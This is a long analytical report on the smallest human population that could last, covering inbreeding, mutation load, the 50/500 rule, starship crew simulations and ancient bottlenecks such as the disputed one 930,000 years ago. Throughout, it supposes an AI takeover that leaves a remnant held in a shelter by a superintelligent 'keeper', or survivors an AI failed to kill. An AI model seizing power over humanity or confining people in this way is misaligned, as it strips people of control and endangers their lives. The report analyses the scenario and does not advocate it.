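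People can grow out of a bottleneck quickly when they have land and food. The Hutterites multiplied about a hundredfold in under 150 years. So a takeover that left a few hundred people in one place would do limited damage to their genes if their numbers could recover. Holding the population at a few hundred forever would do far more damage.

Heterozygosity makes small groups of founders look more genetically diverse than they are, because it depends mostly on the common versions of genes. Suppose one version makes up 10% of all the copies of a gene in the world. The chance that 25 founders all lack it is about 0.5%. If the version makes up only 1% of copies, the chance is about 60%. With 5,000 founders, both versions would almost certainly be present. Most rare versions are useless or harmful, but a few might protect people against a disease that hasn't appeared yet.

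How much lost variation matters depends on how much the group's surroundings change. People in a sealed shelter, with the same food and the same few germs for thousands of years, would have little to adapt to, while farmers in a fenced-off valley would face new diseases and a changing climate. Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014), in *Genetics in conservation management*, think that populations with an effective size below 1,000 aren't doomed in the short or medium term, but that they gradually lose their ability to cope with change.

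### Mutational meltdown

Inbreeding exposes mutations that people already have. Mutational meltdown is slower because it comes mostly from new mutations, and each has to spread through the whole population.

Everyone is born with new mutations. *Extinction vortices are driven more by a shortage of beneficial mutations* (Mawass, Matheson and colleagues, 2024, updated March 2026) gives a lower bound for how many are harmful. About 55% of the 6 billion DNA letters a person inherits from both parents lie outside dead, repetitive sequence. Those letters change 5.7% more slowly over evolutionary time than they would if none of them mattered, so selection must be removing about 5.7% of the mutations there. At a mutation rate of 1.16 in 100 million per letter, that comes to about 2.2 new harmful mutations per person. Some geneticists think the true number is as high as 10.

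In a large population, natural selection keeps slightly harmful mutations rare, since people who have them leave slightly fewer surviving children. In a small population, chance can outweigh selection. Whitlock and Bürger explain in their 2004 review of the theory, *Fixation of New Mutations in Small Populations*, that selection has almost no effect on a mutation when the harm from one copy is below 1/(2Ne), where Ne is the effective population size. That threshold is 0.5% at an effective size of 100 and 0.01% at 5,000. The mutations that do the most damage overall have an effect of about 0.4/Ne, because much worse ones rarely spread and much milder ones do little harm when they do.

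For a long time this has little visible effect, because most species can have more offspring than they need. Eventually that spare capacity runs out and the population starts to shrink. Drift then gets stronger, harmful mutations spread more often, and the population shrinks faster. This last stage, the meltdown proper, is quick compared with the build-up.

If the harm done by new mutations follows an exponential distribution, with many mild mutations and few severe ones, the fraction of fitness lost per generation is roughly

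U / (8 × Ne² × λ)

Here fitness means the average number of surviving children, U is the number of new harmful mutations per person, and λ is the average harm from one copy. If U is 2.2 and λ is 2.5%, a value Whitlock and Bürger use in their examples, a population with an effective size (Ne) of 100 loses about 0.11% of its fitness per generation. If its people could raise three times as many children as they need to replace themselves, that margin would last about 1,000 generations, or 25,000 years. Because Ne is squared, a population with an effective size of 1,000 would last 100 times as long.

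Those numbers are probably too optimistic, since real mutations vary far more in their effects than an exponential distribution allows. Mawass and colleagues use a more uneven distribution, inferred from human DNA. With it, the same calculation gives roughly 12,000 years at an effective size of 100, and under 200,000 years at 1,000. Some older, more pessimistic studies reviewed by Whitlock and Bürger limit how many offspring each individual can have. They found that populations with effective sizes in the hundreds could die out within a few hundred or a few thousand generations (200 generations is 5,000 years).

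All these estimates leave out helpful mutations, which can repair earlier damage or make up for it. In one experiment the review describes, researchers kept populations of a virus with a harmful mutation at effective sizes from 60 to 60,000. All but the smallest recovered nearly all their fitness, mostly through new mutations elsewhere in their genes. Viruses mutate much faster than people, so the experiment shows only that such recovery is possible.

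There must be some size at which helpful and harmful mutations balance. Whitlock and Bürger put it at an effective size in the low hundreds. Mawass and colleagues got about 3,700 from essentially the same model because they used different inputs. Besides the more uneven distribution, they assumed helpful mutations are a thousand times rarer than harmful ones and add only about 0.1% to fitness per copy. By their approximate formula, the critical size would fall by more than half if helpful mutations were ten times as common. Nobody knows the real ratio in people well enough to choose between these figures.

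The main finding of Mawass and colleagues is that small populations also suffer from a shortage of helpful mutations, which they call mutational drought. They assume that one person in 500 is born with a new helpful mutation, so a population of 5,000 gets about ten per generation and loses nearly all of them by chance. A population of 50 gets one every 250 years. In an unchanging environment, the shortage matters almost as much as the build-up of harmful mutations. If the environment gets worse, even slowly, the shortage can matter more, and in one of their examples the critical size rises to about 4,700.

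Simulating whole genomes raised the number of individuals needed in an unchanging environment from about 3,700 to 4,600. Individuals tend to inherit neighbouring genes together, so a helpful mutation can get stuck next to a harmful one.

A remnant of 3,000 would be below these thresholds, but its fitness would decline slowly. In the model, harmful mutations near the critical size reduce fitness by about 10% in 100,000 years, and helpful mutations would make up for more than half of that even at 3,000. According to the paper, coevolution, especially with parasites, is probably the main way an environment gets worse, and a keeper could exclude most parasites from a shelter. So the critical size matters to a keeper that wants humans to last for hundreds of thousands of years, but it has little bearing on whether they would last for 1,000.

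### The 50/500 rule

Conservation managers can't usually run these calculations for each species, so they rely on rules of thumb. The best known dates from 1980, when the geneticist Ian Franklin and the conservation biologist Michael Soulé proposed an effective size of at least 50 to avoid inbreeding depression in the short term, and Franklin proposed 500 to keep a population able to evolve in the long term. Waples notes that the rule helped shape the International Union for Conservation of Nature's criteria for deciding which species are endangered. Two of the thresholds in those criteria, 250 and 2,500 mature individuals, are 50 and 500 divided by an assumed ratio of effective to census size of 0.2.

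Jamieson and Allendorf (2012), in *How does the 50/500 rule apply to MVPs?* (an MVP is a minimum viable population), explain where the 50 came from. Animal breeders had found that selection couldn't keep up with inbreeding depression when the inbreeding coefficient, F, rose by 2–3% per generation. Wild animals might be more vulnerable, so the rule allows only 1%. F rises by 1/(2Ne) per generation, where Ne is the effective population size, so keeping the increase to 1% requires an Ne of at least 50.

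Frankham and colleagues argued that an effective size of 50 is too low. Farm animals have been through bottlenecks and generations of artificial selection, and they have easier lives than wild animals. Even laboratory houseflies suffered from inbreeding after five generations at an effective size of about 90. A survey of wild species found an average of six lethal equivalents per set of genes, counting effects on both fertility and survival. At that rate, five generations at an effective size of 50 would reduce fitness by 26%.

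They thought a 10% loss was tolerable, which by the same calculation requires an effective size of 142. They recommended at least 100, partly because the data were limited and partly because purging might help a little. Without purging, an effective size of 100 would mean a loss of about 14%.

Franklin, Allendorf and Jamieson replied that the 50/500 rule still held and that the proposal to double it neglected purging. In *50/500 rules need upward revision to 100/1000*, Frankham, Bradshaw and Brook (2014) answered that they had reviewed the evidence on purging and reached a different conclusion, and that even doubling the numbers might not be enough.

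The case for 100 is weaker for people in a shelter than for wild animals. With the human figure of 0.7 lethal equivalents instead of six, the estimated loss over five generations at an effective size of 50 falls from 26% of fitness to about 3% of children. These percentages aren't quite comparable, because the human figure leaves out fertility and comes from people who mostly had food and housing. Survivors left to fend for themselves in a ruined landscape might do much worse. But an effective size of 50 looks safe enough for a well-supplied group over a century or so.

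The 500 rests on a different argument. For a trait that many genes influence, such as height, drift removes a fraction 1/(2Ne) of the genetic variation in each generation, and mutation adds some back. The two balance when

Ne = VA / (2 × Vm)

where VA is the genetic variation in the trait and Vm is the amount that mutation adds per generation. If mutation adds a thousandth of VA each time, Ne is 500. Franklin's estimate of Vm came from the number of bristles on the abdomens of fruit flies.

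Lande (1995), in *Mutation and Conservation*, objected that most variation from mutation is useless for adaptation, because mutations with large effects on a trait tend to be very harmful. Only about a tenth of it is usable and nearly harmless. Dividing Vm by ten raises the required Ne tenfold, from 500 to 5,000.

Frankham and colleagues also reached 1,000, but for a different reason. They argued that fitness itself must be able to evolve, and that much of the variation in fitness comes from mildly harmful mutations, some of which would be useful in a different environment. In theory, a population holds nearly the full amount of this variation only if its effective size is about 1,000 or more. They also had data showing that chromosomes with visible mutations were 37% more common in newly caught wild fruit flies than in flies that had spent 51–67 generations at an effective size of 500.

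| Goal | Franklin and Soulé | Frankham and colleagues | Lande |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit inbreeding for about five generations | 50 | 100 | – |
| Keep the ability to evolve indefinitely | 500 | 1,000 | 5,000 |

These are all effective sizes. Frankham and colleagues suggest assuming that the effective size is 0.1–0.2 of the number of adults when no better estimate is available, so 1,000 means 5,000 to 10,000 adults and Lande's 5,000 means 25,000 to 50,000. Human family sizes probably vary less than that ratio implies, which would lower the headcounts, and a keeper that controlled reproduction could lower them further.

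Jamieson and Allendorf agree that a population probably needs to be in the thousands to keep its ability to evolve. They add that the threshold of 500 applies to a whole species, and that a local population can be much smaller if it gets a few migrants. A remnant that lives as one group is the whole species, so it has no source of migrants.

They dispute the step from lost variation to extinction. Most endangered species are in trouble because of hunting, lost habitat or new predators. Their example is the South Island saddleback, a New Zealand bird. The mainland population was genetically much more diverse than the one on Big South Cape Island, but it died out first because introduced predators reached it sooner. When rats got to the island too, people caught 36 birds and moved them to two rat-free islands. There are now more than 2,000 saddlebacks, all descended from the birds on those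 two islands. Similarly, if a human remnant's keeper loses interest, it probably won't matter much whether the remnant's effective population size is 100 or 10,000.

Researchers still use both versions of the rule. A 2025 study of western chimpanzees in Guinea-Bissau, *Estimating the Effective Population Size Across Space and Time*, gives the old and the doubled numbers side by side. *Modelling breeding strategies against genetic defects in a vulnerable cattle breed*, from 2026, applies them to Swedish Mountain cattle, which have an effective size of around 130. That is above the short-term minimum of 100 but far below the long-term minimum of 1,000, which hardly any livestock breeds meet. Farm animals are the closest existing example of a population with a keeper, so their survival below the long-term minimum is mildly reassuring. But many breeds are only a few centuries old, and breeders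 can bring in animals from another breed when their own is in trouble.

### Surveys of other species

The rules above concern only genes. A minimum viable population must also be large enough to survive bad years, disasters and chance runs of deaths. Ecologists have estimated this size for hundreds of species.

Reed, O'Grady and colleagues (2003), in *Estimates of minimum viable population sizes for vertebrates*, simulated 102 species and estimated the population size that would give each a 99% chance of lasting 40 generations. The median was 5,816 adults and the mean was 7,316. Doubling the time a species had been observed raised the estimate by about 67%, because a longer record includes more bad years.

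Traill, Bradshaw and Brook (2007), in *Minimum viable population size*, gathered published estimates for 212 species. Their sources had used different standards, so they adjusted every estimate to a 99% chance of surviving 40 generations, with inbreeding and catastrophes included. The median was 4,169 individuals, with a 95% confidence interval of 3,577 to 5,129. The interval covers only uncertainty about the median, and estimates for individual species vary much more widely.

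Some of these researchers later recommended a general threshold of about 5,000. In *We're sorry, but 50/500 is still too few* (2014), Bradshaw wrote that anyone not aiming for populations in the thousands is, deliberately or not, "managing for extinction". Flather, Hayward and colleagues had already concluded in *Minimum viable populations* (2011) that neither data nor theory supported a single threshold for every species. In *A general target for MVPs* (2011), they reported that reanalysing the 2007 data showed large uncertainty, even between populations of the same species. In *Minimum viable population size: not magic, but necessary* (2011), Brook, Bradshaw and colleagues conceded that the numbers vary substantially and that no obvious threshold exists, but thought that ignoring the numbers would be unwise.

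Much of this argument is about how to spend conservation money on species nobody has studied, so it has little bearing on humans, the most studied animal. Flather and colleagues are clearly right that the median for 212 species isn't an estimate for any one of them. Traill and colleagues had said themselves that each species' number depends on its circumstances. They had also tested whether body weight, generation length, fertility and several other traits could predict it, and found little support for any of them. So we can't infer a number for humans from animals of about the same size.

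Their adjustments are more useful here than their median because they suggest what a keeper could change. Including catastrophes in a model multiplied the minimum population by about 1.5, and including inbreeding multiplied it by about 3.4. If a keeper could prevent every catastrophe, the median would fall from 4,169 to about 2,700. If it could also eliminate inbreeding depression, the median would fall to about 800. These factors are rough, since the statistical model behind them explained only about 6% of the variation between estimates.

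## What simulations say about the smallest lasting human group

Researchers can simulate people directly to estimate how many a lasting group needs, which they can't learn from surveys of wild animals. Most of the simulations model voyages to other stars, in which a crew lives for generations in a closed ship that nobody can join. A remnant in a sealed shelter would be in much the same position. The published minimums range from 22 people to 44,000.

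### How a simulation runs

The astrophysicist Frédéric Marin (2017), in *HERITAGE*, gives a step-by-step account of such a program. It creates each founder individually, with a sex, an age of about 20 and a date of death drawn at random from a bell curve centred on 85 for women and 79 for men. One woman in ten and about one man in seven are infertile. Each fertile woman gets a number of children that she will try to have. The program then repeats the same steps for every year of the voyage:

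1. If a disaster is due, it kills a set share of the group (30% in Marin's runs).
2. People who have reached their date of death die, and accidents kill a few others at random.
3. The program pairs women of the permitted age with randomly chosen men and works out how inbred each couple's child would be. If the figure is above a chosen limit, they have no child.
4. Other couples have a 75% chance of a pregnancy that year. A child who is more than 10% inbred gets half the normal life expectancy.
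5. Everyone left alive becomes a year older.

Groups that start out identical can have very different histories, so Marin simulates each voyage 100 times and averages the results. In one set of ten runs with 60 founders, three groups died out within 1,000 years and the other seven grew until they filled the ship. The minimum size is the smallest starting group that survives in at least a chosen share of runs, such as 95%.

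### Groups of a few dozen to a few hundred

In 2002 the anthropologist John Moore proposed a crew of 150 to 180 for a space voyage of about 200 years. He had written a program to study small bands of early humans spreading into new land. The crew had to be large enough to give everyone at least ten possible spouses within three years of their own age, according to the University of Florida's *Distant space travel better conducted as family affair* (2002). A *New Scientist* report from the same week, which Spudboy100 (2002) copied to a mailing list as *160 for Space Migration*, says 80 people would be enough if women waited until they were 35 to 40 to have children. It also quotes Dennis O'Rourke of the University of Utah, who expected little genetic loss in 200 years and thought the loss wouldn't matter if the travellers later met other people, which a remnant would never do.

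Marin simulated Moore's crew of 150 people in HERITAGE under similar rules, with an average of two children per fertile woman and a disaster in year 75. After 200 years 56 people were left, and in a longer run the group died out around year 470. A starting group of 14,000 did only slightly better in proportion, with 6,171 people left after 200 years.

The birth rule caused most of the trouble. If a tenth of women are infertile and the others average two children, the average across all women is 1.8, too few to replace the group. A population that shrinks by 10% per generation goes from 10,000 people to one in about 87 generations. Starting with ten times as many people adds only 22 generations.

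*Computing the minimal crew* (Marin and Beluffi, 2018) simulates a 6,300-year voyage, the time needed to reach the nearest star at the speed of NASA's Parker Solar Probe. The ship has room for 500 people, and the birth rule changes with the size of the crew. Women have three children on average while there are fewer than 450 people aboard. Above that, nobody may start a pregnancy until deaths have made room. Marin and Beluffi also had to allow births from a younger age, because when women could have children only between 35 and 40, too few adults were of the right age at the same time and the crew still died out. A disaster kills 30% of the crew in year 2500, and the simulation allows no births classed as inbred.

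With fewer than 28 founders, every run failed. About half succeeded with 50 founders, and 94–98% with 68 or more. It took 98 founders for every run to succeed. Those 98 founded a population of about 450, so the result doesn't show that a group held at 98 people would last.

Marin and Beluffi call their figure a lower limit because the program leaves out mutation, selection and genetic drift. These are large omissions over 6,300 years. Everyone aboard would eventually be related, so a ban on inbreeding can only rule out couples who share recent ancestors.

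The heterozygosity formula gives a rough idea of what the program misses. In a group of 450 whose members live for about 80 years and have children at about 36, about 200 people are born per generation, so the effective size is about 200 if family sizes differ only by chance. Such a group would lose about 35% of its heterozygosity during the voyage. The average child would then be more inbred than the child of a brother and sister, and at 0.7 lethal equivalents about 22% of children would die as a result. Three children per fertile woman would leave about 2.1 survivors per woman, barely enough to sustain the group, before allowing for purging or reduced fertility. Live Science's *What's the minimum number of people needed to survive an apocalypse?* reports that Marin and colleagues considered 500 founders a safer choice in a later study.

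*A Model-Based Analysis of the Minimum Size of Demographically-Viable Hunter-Gatherer Populations* (White 2017) describes the simulation closest to a remnant of fixed size. Its model raises everyone's chance of dying when the group is above a set size and lowers it when the group is below. White ran it 5,000 times for nearly every combination of marriage rules and death rates, with starting groups of 2 to 500 people. The smallest size at which 95% of groups lasted 400 years was between 40 and 140, depending on the rules. Of the 67,614 runs with more than 150 people, only nine ended in extinction.

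Marriage rules mattered more than death rates. In a monogamous group that banned marriage between close relatives, quadrupling the death rates raised the minimum from 40 people to 60. Dividing the same group into eight sections whose members could marry only each other raised it from 40 to 130. Anthropologists had long quoted 500 as the minimum size of a hunter-gatherer society, partly because Australian language groups averaged about that size, although many had fewer than 200 members. White found no support for that minimum. But the model leaves out genetics, so it shows only that a group of 150 is unlikely to die out through bad luck in births, deaths and sex ratio.

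### Groups of thousands

Cameron Smith, an anthropologist at Portland State University, recommends far more people for a much shorter trip. *Estimation of a genetically viable population for multigenerational interstellar voyaging* (2014), Smith's study for a starship design project, proposes 14,000 to 44,000 people for a voyage of five generations, or about 150 years. Its safe figure of 40,000 allows for inbreeding, lost genetic variation, changes in the mix of ages and at least one severe catastrophe.

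Much of that number comes from Smith's target for how many people should reach the destination. *World ships* (2020), a review by Smith, Marin and two colleagues, explains that Smith worked backwards from landing at least 10,000 people, roughly the size of the breeding population through much of human history. A crew of 14,000 that lost 30% on the way would land 9,800, so the target accounts for nearly all of the lower figure.

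Smith also simulated closed groups and found that about 2,000 people could last for some centuries, but didn't recommend a group that small. In one batch of runs, several separate villages each started with 1,000 people and could grow to just under 6,000. One village collapsed after a catastrophe left too few people of the right ages and sexes to form couples.

Smith (2016) writes in *Genetics of Interstellar Migration* that crews of a few hundred "might be possible but are risky". Smith told Live Science that populations in the low hundreds can probably survive for many centuries, but compared planning for the bare minimum to flying to New York with just enough fuel to reach the runway. Wall's *Want to Colonize an Alien Planet?* also quotes Smith as preferring large numbers to "barely getting by". Smith and Marin therefore disagree about how much risk to accept, and disagree less than their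 figures suggest about how small a group can survive.

In an informal simulation using death rates from modern Sri Lanka, a group needed about 4,500 people for a 90% chance of lasting 1,000 years, a figure between theirs. The simulation did not count any genetic problems. With bad years added (deaths doubled in about one year in 15 and rose tenfold in one in 150), even 5,000 people had only about a 50% chance. Swedish death rates raised that to about 60%. Letting the population grow by an average of 2% a year reduced the minimum to about 500.

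### Why the answers differ so much

| Estimate | People at the start | Time to last | Control of numbers | Disasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marin and Beluffi | 98 | 6,300 years | Births adjusted every year, up to about 450 people | 30% die in year 2500 |
| White | 40–140 | 400 years | Death rates adjusted to hold the size steady | None |
| Moore | 150–180 | 200 years | Late births | None |
| Informal model | 4,500 | 1,000 years | None stated | None; with bad years, 5,000 have a 50% chance |
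| Smith | 14,000–44,000 | 150 years | Planned mix of ages and sexes | At least one severe catastrophe |

Longer voyages in the table don't consistently have larger crews, since the longest has one of the smallest and the shortest has the largest. The length of time simulated matters most when it is very short. *An Exploration of Mars Colonization with Agent-Based Modeling* (2023) simulated settlements for 28 years, with five runs for each starting size, and counted a settlement as stable if it kept at least ten people or soon recovered to that number. Readly (2023) quotes its conclusion that 22 people could maintain a viable settlement "over the long run". But 28 years is about one generation, so the simulations could hardly detect a shortage of spouses among the settlers' grandchildren.

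How a model controls population size explains more of the difference between estimates. In the models by White and by Marin and Beluffi, a group that shrinks has more births or fewer deaths, so it tends to return to its usual size. Without this correction, a group can shrink over centuries, and starting with more people only delays its extinction. This is probably why a group needed 4,500 people in the informal model but no more than 140 in White's, though neither model included genetics.

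A disaster's timing can matter as much as its size. In an interview with Euronews, Smith asked what would happen if a catastrophe killed 70% of a crew. On the first day of Marin and Beluffi's voyage, it would leave 29 of the 98 founders, and almost every simulated run with 29 founders fails. In year 2500, it would leave about 135 of the 450 people aboard, who could probably recover if enough of them were young. Marin and Beluffi tested only a late disaster, which was less than half as deadly as Smith's.

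*World ships* traces some of the differences to the researchers' backgrounds. Moore was used to thinking about hunter-gatherers, who could move after a local disaster and usually had neighbours to marry. Smith pictured a closed population with nowhere to go. Marin and Beluffi wanted the smallest viable crew, because every extra person makes a ship heavier.

### Survivors without a keeper

People whom an AI had failed to kill would be in a different position from a ship's crew. A commonly cited estimate is that 100 survivors living close together could rebuild the population, since groups of about 70 seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. Luisa Rodriguez, who studied whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, estimates that a viable population needs at least 100 to 1,000 people, with enough of both sexes.

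Rodriguez nonetheless thinks extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors worldwide. That many people could easily include a group of 1,000, but the survivors would be scattered, and they would have to learn to grow food while facing epidemics, droughts and conflict with each other.

Scattering people helps if the risks to each group are independent. Rodriguez gives the example of 800 groups of 10,000 people, where each group has a 99% chance of dying out. The chance that all of them die out is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. It would be the same for 80,000 people in groups of 100, if each group still had a 99% chance of dying out. With 8,000 people there would be only 80 such groups, and the chance of extinction would be 45%.

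But small groups are also more likely to fail. In the informal model, a group's chance of surviving rose roughly in proportion to its size, up to several thousand people. If 100 people have a 1% chance, 5,000 people together have about a 50% chance. If the same 5,000 are split into fifty groups of 100, the chance that at least one group survives is only about 39%. Splitting up is worthwhile only if it protects people from local disasters, which the model left out.

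### What carries over to a kept group

Marin told Euronews that the results apply to any enclosed group that nobody can enter or leave, including survivors of a catastrophe. This is a fair claim about births and deaths. A keeper that prevented famine, war and most disease would make a shelter safer than any ship, so the informal model's 50% chance of survival for 5,000 people, which assumes bad years, would be far too low for a kept group. Smith's figure of 14,000 doesn't apply either, unless the keeper also wants 10,000 people left at the end or expects a disaster it can't prevent.

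Estimates of how many people a settlement needs to do its work don't apply to a shelter run by machines. A 2020 calculation put the minimum for Mars at 110 settlers by comparing the hours of work needed for survival with the hours people have. Larger groups need fewer hours of work per person because people share the equipment for air supply, farming and metalworking, and 110 is the smallest group that can do all the work. The calculation assumes that people can work 31% of the time on average. If they spend ten hours a day on sleep, meals and washing, and a quarter of them can't work, the group's average should be nearer 44%, so 110 may be too high even for Mars.

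White's figure of about 150 applies best to a group kept by a superintelligence. The simulated population has a fixed size, and its hunter-gatherers die at far higher rates than people with modern medicine would. But a keeper that wanted people to choose their own spouses might need somewhat more. If people live to about 80 and ages are evenly spread, a group needs about 250 people for everyone to have ten possible spouses within three years of their age, before ruling out relatives and people who are already married.

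The cap on growth is the main reason a kept group might need more people than a starship crew. Marin and Beluffi's crew grows to more than four times its founding size, which protects it from both bad luck and genetic loss. If a keeper held its group at 150, there would be about 50 births per generation, assuming 80-year lives and 25-year generations. The group's effective size would then be about 50, so it would lose more than 90% of its heterozygosity in 6,300 years, even if it never came close to running out of people.

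Genetics, more than births and deaths, sets the minimum size for a capped group that has to last. With the same lifespans and only chance differences in family size, the headcount has to be about three times the effective size, so an effective size of 500 takes about 1,500 people and one of 5,000 takes about 15,000.

A keeper could also divide the group to guard against disasters it failed to prevent. *World ships* recommends villages of about 1,000 people on one ship, separate enough to quarantine during an epidemic but close enough for people to visit and marry between them. It sketches a ship with eight villages and about 4,000 people in total. The same arrangement in a shelter would limit the damage from a local accident or epidemic while keeping everyone in one breeding population.

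## What past bottlenecks show

White's simulation of hunter-gatherers leaves out genetics, and the formulas for genetic loss leave out events such as murders and shipwrecks. Real groups that shrank to a few hundred people faced all these dangers at once, so their histories are a useful check on the models. Many of these groups did well, including the first Americans and the first New Zealanders, who multiplied quickly. Populations that stayed small for thousands of years did much worse, and a remnant whose keeper capped its numbers would be more like them.

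### Reading population sizes from DNA

Most estimates of ancient population sizes come from the DNA of people alive today. Any two copies of the same stretch of DNA descend from a single earlier copy, where their lines of ancestry meet. Going back in time, the chance that the lines meet is 1/(2Ne) in each generation, so they meet sooner in a small population. The longer they stay apart, the more mutations they pick up, so the number of differences between the two copies shows roughly how long ago the lines met.

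*Divergence, demography and gene loss along the human lineage* estimates the chance that 60 copies of a gene all share an ancestor within the last 2 million years. The chance is 98% if the effective population size had always been 10,000, and 0.4% if it had always been 100,000. About 19% of genes actually have an older common ancestor than that. A fall from 100,000 to 10,000 about 980,000 years ago would explain this figure, and would have left our ancestors far from extinction.

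Another method looks at how common each mutation is. Researchers sequence hundreds or thousands of people and, at every position where their DNA differs, count the copies that have the newer letter. Geneticists call the number of mutations at each count the site frequency spectrum. In a population of constant size with random mating, twice as many mutations appear once in the sample as appear twice, and three times as many appear once as appear three times.

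Population growth and decline distort the pattern. Rare mutations are mostly recent, while very common ones are mostly old and date from a time when the sample's ancestry had narrowed to a handful of lines. A population crash at that time would make those lines meet sooner when traced back, which would change the number of common mutations today. A program can calculate the spectrum that each of many possible histories would produce and keep the history whose spectrum is closest to the real one.

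### The disputed bottleneck 930,000 years ago

Hu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck*, used a new program, FitCoal, to infer population history from 3,154 genomes. In the best-fitting history, our ancestors fell to about 1,280 breeding individuals around 930,000 years ago and stayed there for about 117,000 years. Taub (2024), in *Did Humans Almost Go Extinct 900,000 Years Ago?*, puts the loss at about 98.7% of the population.

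If this bottleneck happened, it is the best evidence that a small remnant could last. At 24 years per generation, 117,000 years is nearly 4,900 generations. Two lines of descent would have had about an 85% chance of reaching a common ancestor in that time, compared with about 2% if the population had stayed at its earlier size of nearly 100,000. By the same formula, the group would have lost 85% of its original heterozygosity, though new mutations would have replaced some of it. On the more pessimistic estimates of mutational meltdown, a population with an effective size of 1,000 lasts less than 200,000 years. Our ancestors would have survived more than half that long without a keeper or medicine, and everyone now alive would descend from them.

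Most specialists who have commented doubt that this bottleneck happened. Deng, Nielsen and Song (2024), in *A previously reported bottleneck in human ancestry 900 kya*, point out that Hu and colleagues found evidence of it in African genomes but not in non-African ones. Non-Africans split from their closest African relatives less than 100,000 years ago, and even the most distantly related African groups split less than 400,000 years ago. Everyone alive therefore has the same ancestors 900,000 years ago, so a crash at that time should show up in all our genomes.

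Deng and colleagues also tested the method. They used another program, mushi, to find a history with only a mild decline that would produce almost the same site frequency spectrum as the severe bottleneck. They then simulated DNA under that milder history and ran three programs on the results. Relate and MSMC2, which use the arrangement of genetic differences along the chromosome, recovered something close to the mild decline. FitCoal returned a sharp, severe bottleneck that wasn't in the simulated history, even though the researchers had given it the exact expected spectrum, with no random noise.

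*Insufficient evidence for a severe bottleneck in humans* (Cousins and Durvasula, 2025) found that the history with the bottleneck fits the real data worse than a history without it. Genetic evidence from so long ago is also thin. With an effective size of 10,000, two lines of descent traced back from the present have about an 86% chance of having met by 930,000 years ago, and they hold no information about the time before they met. Aylwyn Scally, a geneticist at Cambridge, told Taub that genetic differences between living people reveal very little about anything before about 200,000 years ago.

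Archaeologists also objected. Nicholas Ashton of the British Museum said that a global crash doesn't fit the fossils and tools from the period, the Taipei Times (2023) reported. The team replied that the people then living in Europe and Asia might not be our ancestors. That is a reasonable answer, but it narrows the claim, because only our own ancestors would have fallen to about a thousand people while other human populations lived elsewhere.

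In July 2026 the original team answered its critics in Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *Severe bottleneck of ancient Homo populations*. The team ran ten billion simulations to get a benchmark for the site frequency spectrum and compared FitCoal and mushi with it. According to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Ancient Bottleneck of Homo Populations Shown by High-precision Computation and Fossil Evidence* (2026), FitCoal matched the benchmark in 194 of 215 categories and was off by at most one generation in the others, while mushi was off by about two orders of magnitude. When the team simulated DNA with a severe bottleneck in its history, only FitCoal detected it. The team also now reports no significant difference between the bottlenecks in African and non-African genomes, which would remove the oddest feature of the 2023 result.

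The reply weakens the criticism somewhat. If the spectrum that Deng and colleagues gave FitCoal contained mushi's errors, their test was less reliable than it looked. But the criticism is that FitCoal reports bottlenecks that never happened, and finding a bottleneck in data that has one doesn't answer that. Accurate arithmetic doesn't answer it either, because quite different histories can produce the same spectrum. Mushi's faults also can't explain why Relate and MSMC2, which don't rely on it, recovered the mild decline. The FitCoal team also cites a gap in the African fossil record, climate shifts and the fusion of two ape chromosomes into our chromosome 2. These are compatible with a crash, but the fossil gap could also exist because few fossils from that period survived or have been found.

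The argument so far assumes that our ancestors were one well-mixed population, which may be wrong. Cousins, Scally and Durbin (2025), in *A structured coalescent model reveals deep ancestral structure*, explain that for any history of a mixed population changing size, there is another in which populations of constant size split and rejoin, and lines of descent meet at exactly the same rate. They distinguished the two by how meeting times change from one stretch of DNA to the next. In their best model, two populations split about 1.5 million years ago and mixed again about 300,000 years ago, contributing around 80% and 20% of our ancestry.

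This model also has a severe bottleneck, in the larger contributor just after the split, and it fits the data less well without one. But that bottleneck is hundreds of thousands of years earlier than the one Hu and colleagues reported, and the other population had an effective size of around 39,000 in the meantime. So even if some of our ancestors went through a very small bottleneck, plenty of other people were probably alive, including some whose descendants later had children with theirs. The 930,000-year-old bottleneck remains possible, but it is too uncertain to support any forecast about a remnant.

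### Leaving Africa, and the Toba eruption

Most of the ancestry of people outside Africa comes from a group that left the continent, probably 50,000 to 70,000 years ago. *Inferring the Joint Demographic History of Multiple Populations* compared site frequency spectra from Africa, Europe and East Asia and estimated that the group's effective size was about 2,100. Its descendants later split into a European founding population with an effective size of about 1,000 and an East Asian one of about 510. The East Asian bottleneck was more severe in 92 of 100 reruns on resampled data. The dates are much less certain, and the model's estimate of when the group left Africa could be wrong by 100,000 years or more.

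*Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* finds that southern Africa's effective population size was large for several hundred thousand years and reached about 30,000 around 200,000 years ago. So the people who left Africa went through a bottleneck, but many more people remained there.

The out-of-Africa bottleneck still gives a sense of how much genetic loss people can live with. Europeans and East Asians have roughly a quarter less heterozygosity than Africans, and billions of them are in good health. A remnant with an effective size of 500 would take about 7,000 years to lose a quarter of its heterozygosity. The comparison makes the remnant's prospects look slightly better than they are, because the people who left Africa kept growing in number and spreading afterwards, and natural selection removes harmful mutations more effectively in large populations.

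A popular explanation for the low genetic diversity of humans is the eruption of Toba, a volcano in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. It was the largest eruption of the last 2 million years. The archaeologist Stanley Ambrose proposed in 1998 that it caused a volcanic winter that killed most of humanity and left perhaps 3,000 to 10,000 survivors. This would closely parallel a takeover, because a sudden global disaster would have left a few thousand people in scattered refuges.

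The evidence has gone against the idea that the Toba eruption nearly wiped out humanity. Archaeologists in southern India found similar stone tools just below and just above the Toba ash. Mud from the bottom of Lake Malawi shows no long cold spell in East Africa at the time. On the South African coast, people at Pinnacle Point lived through the eruption, and the site became busier afterwards. If the species had nearly died out, the genomes of Africans and everyone else should show a sharp population crash at that date. African genomes don't, and the drop in the rest of the world is easier to explain by a small group leaving Africa. Toba may have killed many people near Sumatra, but few researchers now think it came close to ending humanity, so it can't serve as a precedent for survival in scattered refuges.

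### The first Americans and the first New Zealanders

Settlers of empty land offer better evidence, because researchers know roughly when they arrived and what happened next. Hey (2005), in *On the Number of New World Founders*, estimated how many people founded the population of the Americas by comparing nine stretches of DNA in Asians and Native Americans. The model starts with one population that splits in two, after which each part can grow or shrink and people can move between them. In the best-fitting version, the ancestral Asian population had an effective size of about 9,000, and about 0.8% of it, an effective size of about 70, founded the American population.

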